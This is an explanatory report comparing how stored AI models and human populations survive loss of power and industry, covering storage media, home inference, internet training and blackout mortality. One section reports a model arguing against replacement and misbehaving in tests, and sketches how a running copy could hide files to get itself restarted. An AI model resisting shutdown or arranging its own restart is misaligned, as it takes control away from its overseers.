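Whether computing would end depends on how fast people, or machines, could rebuild the chip industry. If rebuilding took 20 years, in line with Lee's guess of decades, 9% attrition would leave 17% of the accelerators working, enough to help with the rebuilding. If chips instead wear out as in the Weibull example, almost none would still work by then.

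## Stored models that need no power and bodies that always do

Even if every accelerator in the world wore out, the models that ran on them could survive as stored files, which need no power. Switching a model off loses only unsaved work, such as a half-finished conversation.

An idle server still uses power to keep a model's weights loaded in its accelerators' memory. A blackout erases that copy, but the original remains stored on a drive.

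### Why bodies can't be switched off

Complete rest cuts a person's energy use by only about 40%. The remaining 60% or so keeps the organs working, and a person can't stop using it for a week and then resume.

The brain is the main reason people need air so urgently. It takes 20–25% of the blood the heart pumps and stores no nutrients, according to *Clinical pathophysiology of hypoxic ischemic brain injury after cardiac arrest*. When the heart stops, people lose consciousness within seconds, and brain cells die within minutes. Choking or drowning can take longer to do this because the lungs still hold some oxygen, according to *The clinical effects of cerebral near-infrared spectroscopy monitoring (NIRS) versus no monitoring*.

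Without water, the body at first maintains its blood volume by drawing fluid from its cells and the spaces between them. Tipton and Montgomery describe headaches after a loss of about 5% of body weight, and weakness and faintness at 8–10%. Hunger strikers who refuse both food and fluids die within about a week, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*.

Starvation is slower because the body can burn its own tissue for energy. It uses up its carbohydrate in the first few days, then burns mostly fat for some weeks, then protein from its muscles. It also uses less energy as it starves, and can cut its rate of protein loss by three quarters over 28 days. This is the closest people come to a low-power mode, and it lasts for weeks or a few months.

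### A large model on a memory card

The size of a stored model is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits (one byte) each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single ordinary drive. It takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at four.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes one of the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. The formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes, but Willison (2026) reports that the download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because the format needs some extra numbers and parts of the model use more bits. The download would still fit on a two-terabyte microSD card, such as the one in Android Central's *Lexar's 2TB Silver Plus made me excited about MicroSD cards again*.

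### How long storage lasts without care

Published lifetimes for storage media vary widely. The Government of Canada's *Electronic media collections care for small museums and archives* gives flash memory 10 to 100 years and calls all its figures rough estimates. *Longevity of Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays*, which also comes from the Canadian Conservation Institute, gives different figures for some discs, including 20 to 50 years for rewritable Blu-rays, compared with 10 to 20 in the first source.

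Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives (SSDs), USB sticks and memory cards, stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The standards body JEDEC sets minimums for how long a drive must keep its data without power. VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power* lists these minimums as one year at 30 °C for consumer drives and three months at 40 °C for data center drives. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* advises owners to power a system up for at least two weeks after two months off.

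These minimums apply to worn drives and are far shorter than the estimate of 10 to 100 years. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that a drive must meet them after its owner has written as much data to it as its rating allows.

Two small tests fit this explanation. In Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues*, an SSD with more than four times its rated wear had four corrupt files after two years without power, while a nearly new one had none. 3DTested's *Unpowered flash drive data retention test shows promising results after six years* (2026) describes ten USB sticks that a blogger filled in 2020, and none of those checked so far has lost any data. Since an owner writes a model's weights only once, a new drive should keep them far longer than the JEDEC minimums, though a heavily used drive from a data center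 might not.

Hard disks have moving parts that can seize even when the data is intact. Canada's guide puts their lifespan at two to five years. But Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024) reports that about a fifth of the 1990s drives that clients ask the archiving company Iron Mountain to work on are unreadable, so about four-fifths still work after 25 years or more.

Tape may outlast the machines that read it. HPE promises that its cartridges in the common LTO format will last up to 30 years in good conditions. According to IDM's *LTO-10 Breaks the Mold* (2025), earlier generations of LTO drive could read at least the previous generation's tapes, but the newest generation, LTO-10, can't. Anyone storing an older tape therefore needs to keep a drive that can read it.

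Glass could last far longer than any of these. In Microsoft's Project Silica, a laser writes hundreds of layers of data inside a glass plate two millimetres thick. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* reports that the method now works in the borosilicate glass used in cookware, and that accelerated ageing tests suggest the data would last at least 10,000 years. The technology is not yet for sale, and Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, names the laser as the only remaining obstacle. Reading a plate takes a microscope and machine-learning software, so a model stored in glass would need another trained model to decode it.

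| Medium | Canadian guide's estimate | Other evidence | Space needed for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | 10–100 years | At least 3 months to a year for worn drives | One 2-terabyte card |
| Hard disk | 2–5 years | About four-fifths of one archive's 1990s drives still readable | One drive |
| Digital tape | 5–10 years | Up to 30 years, according to HPE | About a twentieth of an LTO-10 cartridge |
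| Recordable Blu-ray | 5–10 years | Poor stability in ageing tests | 63 single-layer discs |
| CD-R with a gold layer | More than 100 years | The most stable disc in the institute's ranking | About 2,200 discs |
| Glass | Not listed | At least 10,000 years, according to ageing tests | One 2-terabyte plate |

### Copies and checks

Copying protects data better than any single medium. The Canadian guide recommends three copies on two types of media, with one copy at another site. According to a note from the drive maker Solidigm, data on flash can last indefinitely if the owner rewrites it before each retention period ends.

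Copies help most when someone checks them and replaces any that have failed. Suppose each of three copies has a 10% chance of failing in any five-year period, independently of the others. If nobody checks them for 50 years, the chance of losing all three is about 28%. If someone checks them every five years and replaces the failed ones, that chance falls to about 1%. Copies in the same building don't fail independently, since one fire can destroy them all.

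The usual check is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If one bit of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. A hash can show that a file is damaged but can't repair it. Drives also store extra bits that let them correct small errors. The nearly new SSD in the two-year test had corrected more than 400 such errors.

An owner can often rebuild an intact model file from two damaged copies. Suppose the owner divides Kimi K3's file into one-megabyte blocks, records a hash of each, and stores a copy of the file on each of two drives. If three blocks in every 10,000 went bad on each drive, independently of the other, each drive would have about 470 bad blocks. The chance that at least one block was bad on both drives would be only about one in eight.

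### What a model needs to start again

Restarting a stored model requires a readable file and software that fits the model. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers of two main kinds and 896 groups of weights called experts, of which it uses 16 for each small piece of text. The weights are unusable without a program that combines these parts correctly. Owners can store the program with the weights, but it may depend on a particular kind of chip.

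The model then needs hardware and electricity. Eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the power for other equipment, they would draw about 11 kilowatts, or about the power used by 110 human bodies.

Finally, something has to start the program. In a data center, this can happen automatically when power returns if engineers have set it up that way. A memory card in a drawer needs a person or a robot to plug it in.

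| Requirement | How long it lasts without care | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes to days after a grid failure | Restore the grid or find a generator |
| Readable medium | Months for worn flash, decades for good tape | Use another copy, if one exists |
| Drive to read the medium | Probably years to decades | Find or rebuild an old one |
| Software | As long as its own medium | Rewrite it from a description of the model |
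| Accelerators | Years to decades | Make new ones, or use slower processors |
| Someone or something to start it | As long as a person, robot or automatic system is there | Teach someone else, or build another machine |

Electricity fails first but is the easiest to restore. The first permanent loss would probably be a model stored as a single copy on worn flash memory. If the owner has several good copies, the machines needed to read and run them are likely to become a problem before the data does.

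### One week and fifty years

A model stored on an unplugged solid-state drive will almost certainly survive a week's blackout, because even the shortest minimum retention period in the JEDEC standard is about thirteen weeks. When the power returns, its owner can plug in the drive and run the model as before. A person would probably die after a week without water.

Data is much harder to preserve for fifty years, though one tape lasted that long. In 2025, researchers at the University of Utah found a magnetic tape from June 1974 that held UNIX V4, a version of the operating system that historians had thought lost. The university no longer had a machine that could read the tape, according to SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot* (2026), so the researchers took it to the Computer History Museum. A curator there used a modified drive to record the raw magnetic signal, and software turned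 the signal back into data. The tape's checksums confirmed that the data was intact. Within hours of getting the file, enthusiasts had UNIX V4 running in an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer.

However, industry had kept going for those fifty years. The museum had a suitable drive, computers were far better than in 1974, and volunteers had spent decades restoring other versions of UNIX. The tape also held only 2.4 megabytes. Kimi K3 is about 620,000 times larger, and modern tape stores data much more densely.

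After fifty years without industry, a single flash drive or hard disk would probably be useless. A good tape might still hold its data, but a working tape drive would be difficult to find. If accelerators kept failing at the 3–9% a year estimated from Meta's logs, between 1% and 22% of them would still work, or fewer if they wear out with age. Chips kept switched off in dry storage might last longer. Electricity might be the smallest problem, since a small water turbine can supply 11 kilowatts. The model would most likely stay dormant until people had rebuilt much of the electronics industry, and by then they could perhaps train a new one.

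### Seeds, grain, books and embryos

Seeds are the closest natural match to a dormant model. They can be stored for years in a cold vault, but they slowly die, so seed banks have to regrow them. As with models, copies at another site protect against loss. In 2015, scientists cut off from their seed bank near Aleppo by Syria's civil war withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard vault in Norway and planted them elsewhere. Unlike a stored model, a seed can start growing without anyone deciding to plant it, since it needs only warmth, air and water, which rain can supply.

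Stored grain lets people go longer without a harvest, much as a diesel tank lets a data center run longer without grid power. But the people still have to eat, and each needs about 260 kilograms of dry grain per year.

Books hold knowledge for centuries without power, and anyone who knows the language can read them. They also work well for small programs. The core of UNIX V4 is under 9,000 lines of code, short enough for one programmer to print and understand. But printing Kimi K3's weights would take about a billion pages.

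People have also had babies from embryos frozen for about 30 years, but stored embryos need regular supplies of liquid nitrogen and then a living woman to carry them. Humanity has no stored copy that could restart the species if everyone died. It has lasted about 300,000 years because each generation raised the next before dying. People could run a stored model again after a century, but humans would die out if nobody were born for one lifetime. As long as births continue, though, humanity doesn't need anyone outside the species to keep it going.

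### When people decide not to run a model

Even when the drive, software, chips and power all work, people may decide never to run a stored model again. The model can't object, bargain or repair its own storage. It will run again only if someone reverses that decision or violates it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to keep running them, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

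Companies keep some retired models available, or bring them back, because people like them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) says the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, many of whom were attached to it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 after a public outcry.

Anthropic keeps model weights partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent replacement. Promising to preserve the weights might make such behaviour less likely, since shutdown would then be reversible. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom (2025) objects that nobody should deploy an AI system that people have to placate. Haggstrom also argues that keeping the weights of a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous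 may be reckless, because someone could steal them or another AI system could copy them out. One reader suggested storing such a model offline in a high-security building, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

Haggstrom's objection is strongest where the people guarding the weights are unreliable or the AI systems around them are capable. A dormant model can't escape by itself, but a running copy could arrange in advance to be restarted, for example by hiding a file on someone else's server along with a program to start it.

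A ban is also harder to enforce when many people have copies. Moonshot AI can stop running Kimi K3, but it can't recall the downloads. If 1,000 people held copies and each had a 0.1% chance of running theirs in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

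## Running AI on home computers and phones

Some stored models can run again without a data center. Kimi K3 needs eight data center GPUs, but a smaller open-weight model can run on a laptop or a phone. If every data center shut down, AI systems could therefore keep running in homes and offices. Most would be small models, perhaps six months to two years behind the best, and their owners would struggle to train better ones.

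### Why memory limits a small machine

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once before starting on the next token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that the chip's arithmetic units mostly sit idle while this data arrives. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second:

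most tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes per second and the model takes up 20 gigabytes, the limit is 50 tokens per second. *RUBATO* (2026) assumes that real GPUs reach about 75% of the limit, which would be about 38 tokens per second here.

The table applies the rule to a model with 8 billion weights at four bits each, which takes up 4 gigabytes. The laptop bandwidths come from *metalSPARSE* (2026) and the others from Patel and Singh.

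| Machine | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Limit (tokens per second) | At 75% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 77 | 19 | 14 |
| Apple laptop with an M2 chip | 100 | 25 | 19 |
| Apple laptop with an M5 chip | 153 | 38 | 29 |
| Nvidia H100 in a data center | 3,350 | 838 | 628 |

*GreenBench* (2026) timed models on an Apple computer and found that doubling the number of weights cut the speed by about 45%, close to the 50% the rule predicts.

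The model also has to fit in memory. *metalSPARSE* reports that on an Apple machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, the GPU should use no more than about 5.7 gigabytes, and that going over this limit makes it run far more slowly. A larger model has to be read from the drive, which is much slower than memory. In *Cacheable by Design?* (2026), a 134-gigabyte model running this way wrote 0.44 tokens per second, so a 300-word answer would take about 15 minutes. Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to the data protection company Druva. At four bits each, those weights take up 25 gigabytes. The same drive would need about ten seconds per token to read them, so a 300-word answer would take more than an hour.

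When a model uses only some of its weights for each token, as Kimi K3 does, the device reads fewer weights but still needs enough memory to hold them all. On small devices, this may not save much time. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, compared a model of this kind with an ordinary one that uses the same number of weights per token. The first model was about 10% slower on a laptop and 31% slower on a smaller device, where it also used about twice as much energy. They tested only one such model.

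Power and heat set another limit. A phone has a small battery, and because it has no fan, it slows down when it gets hot. A gaming PC can run at full speed for as long as its owner will pay for the electricity and tolerate the heat.

Data centers do far more work with each chip by serving many people at once. An H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but a single conversation needs only about one calculation per byte. When many people use the same model, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all their conversations. A home machine can do this too, but each conversation takes up extra memory, and most home machines have one user.

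### How far home models trail the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and xAI's Grok 4, also released in July 2025, scored 87%. The real gap may be wider, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

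Open-weight models come closer to the best models when size isn't limited. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this gap has widened slightly since October 2025. But the largest open models don't fit on a gaming GPU. Kimi K3's file is about 49 times the size of the RTX 5090's 32-gigabyte memory.

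A machine with a lot of ordinary memory can run larger models. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) cites a system that runs DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, at about 16 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but the machine would need more than 336 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical PC has.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk for AI engineers, forecasts that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 graphics card will be able to run a model that matches GLM 5.2, one of today's largest open models. If GLM 5.2 is about four months behind the best closed models, home users would be almost two years behind them. This is one engineer's forecast, but it suggests the lag may be longer than Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months.

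### How much computing power is outside data centers

Phones are the easiest home devices to count. In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), Shen, Zhu and colleagues estimate that all the phones made from 2020 to 2024 have a combined peak computing power of 9,278 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

For data centers, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Patel and Singh put each H100 at about 990 trillion calculations per second, which makes the total roughly 15,500 exaFLOPS. By these estimates, phones had about 60% as much computing power as data centers at the end of 2025.

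The phone figure is probably too high. It implies that manufacturers made 2 billion phones in 2024, but they sold about 1.2 billion. Many phones from 2020 are also no longer in use. However, the figure leaves out PCs, and phones can calculate faster at the low precision that is enough for AI models. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) also describes the total computing power of devices outside data centers as comparable to the cloud's, though it says the devices are idle for only about eight hours a day.

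Shen and colleagues calculate that about 30 iPhones can match an H100, but they use the H100's speed for high-precision arithmetic, 59 trillion calculations per second. If its speed is taken as 990 trillion, matching it would take about 500 iPhones.

Computing capacity is also growing faster in data centers than on home devices. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, while Shen and colleagues put the growth of home and other edge devices at 1.28-fold. At those rates, the 60% would fall below 25% by the end of 2026. Gaming GPUs suit AI better than phones do, but they are a small part of Nvidia's business. Epoch AI reports that data centers have brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024.

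Owners have never made more than a tiny share of this computing power available. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, used people's computers to simulate proteins and peaked at 2.43 exaFLOPS. That equals about 2,500 H100 chips, while Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has the equivalent of about 300,000.

### Splitting one model among many homes

Computers in several homes can together run a model that is too large for any one of them if each holds some of the model's layers. The first computer runs its layers and sends the result to the next, until the last computer finishes, and they repeat this process for every token.

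When a model is split among distant computers, the slow links between them take up much of the running time. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a model with 30 billion weights among three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the sites took 57% of the time, compared with 18% inside one data center. They then built a better system and tested it at 20 megabits per second, the low end for home connections. The system produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about two per second for each.

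Every extra machine adds a delay, so *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few machines as possible for each copy of a model and keeps them in the same region.

Running Kimi K3 would take at least 49 RTX 5090s. If each transfer between them took 20 milliseconds, a token would take about a second even if the GPUs did their work instantly. Some machines would also be unavailable because people restart their computers, lose their connections or play games. If each machine were available 99% of the time, all 49 would be available at once only 61% of the time, so the group would need spare machines holding the same layers.

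### Training over the internet

Training is harder to spread across machines because their copies of the model must stay in sync. In the simplest method, the machines exchange corrections to every weight after each step. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

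Researchers have reduced the amount of data machines exchange during training by letting each machine train alone for many steps between exchanges. The machines also send only the most important corrections to the model, with the values rounded. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed the corrections more than 146-fold. Their machines trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time.

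These methods waste some of the computing. Epoch AI cites research in which using eight groups of machines instead of one had the same effect as cutting the computing by a third. Epoch AI extends that trend to estimate that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a data center to get the same result. Machines that drop out add to the waste. *Go With The Flow* (2025) points out that in one method of splitting a model for training, a machine that fails to respond can force the others to redo the whole calculation.

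The table shows some of the largest internet runs of 2025 and 2026, along with a contest that took a different approach. Details of the last two entries come from Cruz's *Orion-100B* and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

| Run | Weights | Training | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Extra training for an existing model | More than 800 machines writing practice answers |
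| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens, stopped after about two days | 48 single A100s in five US data centers |
| Teutonic-I | 10 billion | 70-day contest to improve one model | Competitors who trained separately |

The two biggest runs did not use home computers. Eight B200s draw about 8 kilowatts without the rest of the machine, and Cruz says renting them costs about $50 an hour. Orion-100B needed only one GPU from each participant because it split the model among 16 machines, but their median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, about 14 times that of a typical home.

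Orion-100B trained at about 65% of data center speed, according to Cruz, whose company built the system. It processed about 9,000 tokens per second, so matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years. Cruz lists home machines as a later step.

Covenant-72B is the stronger evidence because its developers finished it. It performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, after training on about half as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

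In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the largest AI training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest data center runs. Epoch AI didn't expect slow connections to prevent much bigger internet runs, but getting enough chips is a harder problem. Judging by the size of Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it thought today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest AI training runs, but Epoch AI still didn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade.

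Large companies have less reason to use home computers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run that would be spread across a dozen sites but would still depend on data centers.

### What dispersal changes

Spreading AI across homes would make it less dependent on a few large targets. The strikes of March 2026 disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, whereas a fire in one house stops only the machines in that house. Homes also need no cooling towers or coolant loops. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and similar overhead can increase an AI data center's power use by as much as 40% over what its computing equipment needs. A home avoids most of that overhead unless the owner runs the air conditioning.

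Blackouts would disrupt AI running on home computers more than AI running in data centers, because few homes have a generator. In the Iberian blackout, most large data centers kept running while millions of homes lost power. A model split among those homes would have lost its internet connections as well as its power.

Home computers and phones depend on many of the same chip factories as data centers. If those factories stopped, the number of AI systems running on home devices would also fall as the devices broke down and could not be replaced.

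The biggest change would be in who can switch the machines off. A few companies control most of the computing that AI runs on today. If AI systems were spread across personal devices, the machines would have millions of owners, each able to unplug only their own. In Emerson's terms, the AI systems would depend completely on these owners as a group but very little on any one of them.

### A laptop and a solar panel

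A laptop with its own solar panel could run an AI model without an electric grid. An Apple laptop with an M2 chip and 8 gigabytes of memory can run the 8-billion-weight model from the first table at 19 tokens per second. In a sunny place, a 100-watt panel averages about 25 watts over day and night. If the laptop draws 20 watts while working, the panel could power it almost all the time, with an external battery for the hours of darkness. It would write more than a million words a day, using a fifth as much power as a human body.

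A model small enough to run on a home computer could be fairly capable. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024, had scored 60%. However, a model this small can store far fewer facts than a larger one, and its developers may have tuned it to the test.

A laptop running an AI model on solar power needs no power company, fuel delivery or internet connection, but someone has to clean the panel, fix loose cables and replace the battery, which loses capacity over years of daily use. If the processor or memory fails, the replacement parts come from the same supply chain as any other computer's. The model could explain how to repair a water pump, but a person or a robot would have to do the work. Rebuilding industry from that starting point would be far harder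 than keeping the laptop running.

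## How well people survive without electricity and industry

Humans lived without electricity for nearly all of their history, and the species would almost certainly survive losing it permanently. But billions of people might die, because the world's population now exceeds eight billion and relies on industry to grow, transport and preserve much of its food.

### From one person to the whole species

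A group is self-sufficient if it can keep going indefinitely without outside supplies. Whether a group of humans is self-sufficient depends on its size.

A person with land, seed, tools and farming experience could live alone for years. Most people in cities have none of these, and anyone living alone eventually gets sick or old. People in a village can share the work, nurse the sick and raise children. Many villages grow most of their own food, but few make their own tools or medicines.

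| Group | Could it live without electricity and factories? | What it would probably lack first |
|---|---|---|
| One person | For years with land and skills, for days or weeks in a typical city flat | Clean water, then food |
| A farming village | Probably for good, with more sickness and earlier deaths | Medicines, then metal tools |
| Today's population | No | Food in the places where people live |
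| The species | Almost certainly | Nothing essential, if a few thousand people can stay in contact |

### What a long blackout stops first

Anything that runs directly on grid power stops at once, as trains and card payments did in the Iberian blackout. Other services last as long as their batteries, tanks or stocks. The times below are approximate and assume no help arrives.

| Time without power | What fails | What can delay it |
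|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Card payments, lifts, traffic lights, fuel pumps | Cash, generators |
| Hours | Mobile phones, home medical equipment, refrigerators | Spare batteries, keeping the refrigerator shut |
| One to a few days | Tap water, first on high floors and hills | Water towers, generators at pumping stations |
| Several days | Food in shops, fuel for trucks and hospital generators | Rationing |
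| Weeks to months | Supplies of medicine, dialysis, water treatment | Stocks of drugs and chemicals |
| A season or more | Harvests | Stored grain, farming by hand |

According to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014), 70% of American food is refrigerated at some point between farm and table. Without refrigeration, meat, fish and dairy products are safe for only about two hours. A closed refrigerator adds a few hours, after which people have to live on dry and tinned food.

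At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, William Graham agreed that an average city has about three days' food. Graham had chaired a government commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks, and the hearing's transcript was published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon that explodes high above a country. It can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area.

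Each failure also speeds up others. A water company can run its pumps on a diesel generator, but the diesel comes by truck, and the truck needs fuel too. Pry, who had worked for Graham's commission, told Congress that a long nationwide blackout would "within days stop everything". The longest blackout in American history, which affected only one island territory, did less damage than that.

### Counting the dead in Puerto Rico

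Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed its power grid. The utility took 328 days, until August 2018, to reconnect nearly all of its customers, according to Good Morning America (2018).

Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018. In the just over 100 days between the storm in September 2017 and the end of that year, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines, and nearly 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needs electricity.

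A month after Hurricane Maria, only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis centers ran short of generator fuel and clean water, and some had to bring in generators and filters from the mainland.

Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. Doctors had no clear guidelines for certifying deaths in a disaster, and many death certificates therefore left out the storm's role, according to Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria to nearly 3,000* (2018). Later studies compared all deaths with the number expected in a normal year. The main ones were a study by Kishore's team, one whose findings appear in George Washington University's *GW Report Delivers Recommendations Aimed at Preparing Puerto Rico for Hurricane Season*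 (2018), and *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*.

| Source | Deaths | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's first count | 64 | To early December 2017 | Deaths that officials had confirmed as storm-related |
| *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* | 1,650 | Mid-September to March | Comparison with the same months a year earlier |
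| George Washington University | 2,975 | September to February | Comparison with expected deaths, allowing for people who had left |
| Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 | 20 September to 31 December | Household survey |

Migration probably explains much of the gap between 1,650 and 2,975. Many people left the island after the storm, so fewer deaths would have been expected among those who stayed. A simple comparison with the previous year does not account for this.

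The survey gave the highest and least certain estimate, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498. It found 38 deaths after the storm among about 9,500 people, about 15 more than expected at the 2016 death rate. The estimate scales up those extra deaths to the whole population. The Cato Institute, a think tank that puts the toll at about 1,100, objects that so few deaths can't support an estimate for the whole island. But the survey also probably missed some deaths, because nobody was left to answer for people who had lived alone. Adjusting for this and for household size raises its estimate to 5,740.

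Puerto Rico's government adopted the estimate of 2,975 deaths, or about one in every 1,100 residents. This is the best of these estimates because it uses death records and allows for migration. Wind and floods caused some of the deaths, but families in the survey blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or missing medical care, and only about a tenth directly on the hurricane.

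Remote districts went without power the longest, and in the most remote group, 83% of households had none before the end of the year. Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and death rates. The survey recorded only 38 deaths, so it could easily have missed a link, but it doesn't suggest that being without power is more dangerous in a village than in a city.

Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found 2–6% more deaths in the days after smaller outages in New York City, and about 11% more in the three days after a typhoon blacked out Tokyo in 2019. These places could still get fuel, food and repair crews from outside. After a worldwide blackout, no region could get spare supplies from a place with working power.

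### Fertilizer, grain stocks and small farms

Plants need nitrogen to grow, and since the early twentieth century factories have supplied much of it through the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) estimates that 48% of people, about 3.9 billion today, depend on this fertilizer for their food. The 48% comes from a chart published in 2008, and Our World in Data assumes the share hasn't changed since. A separate estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019 supports that assumption.

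Losing the fertilizer wouldn't starve all these people at once, because the world keeps some food in reserve. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that global reserves hold enough food for four to seven months. Harvests would also continue at a lower level, so the reserves would only have to cover the shortfall. If harvests fell 40% short, the reserves would last 10 to 17 months. People could extend this by eating grain that now goes to livestock. But a national reserve may be hundreds of kilometres from the people who need it.

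Farms smaller than two hectares grow roughly a third of the world's food. Many of them plant and harvest by hand, so they could continue without diesel. But many smallholders also depend on buying fertilizer, improved seed and some of their food.

### A model of harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far harvests would fall if a catastrophe shut down electricity and industry worldwide. They studied wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. Their maps divide the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and include data on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil for each cell.

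They then fitted an equation for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>p</sub>x<sub>p</sub>

Each x is a condition in a cell, such as the amount of nitrogen, and each β measures how strongly yields vary with it. Because the left side is a logarithm, losses multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing fertilizer cut it by 20%, the farm would keep 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of its harvest.

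In the simulated catastrophe, farmers use up leftover fertilizer and pesticides in the first year. The fertilizer provides about 12% of the normal amount of nitrogen, and the pesticides are a similar share of normal use. Tractors keep running because stored diesel exceeds what farms burn in a year, but irrigation that relies on electric or diesel pumps stops at once. From the second year, farmers have no synthetic fertilizer, pesticides or fuel, and use cattle to pull ploughs and supply manure.

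| Crop or region | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% | About 48% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | About 44% |
| Asia | About 32% on average over both years | Only slightly worse than the first year |
| Africa | About 26% on average over both years | Only slightly worse than the first year |

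Without industry, crop yields fall most in places that use the most industrial inputs, by up to 75% in parts of central Europe. Soybeans do well in the first year because they take nitrogen from the air.

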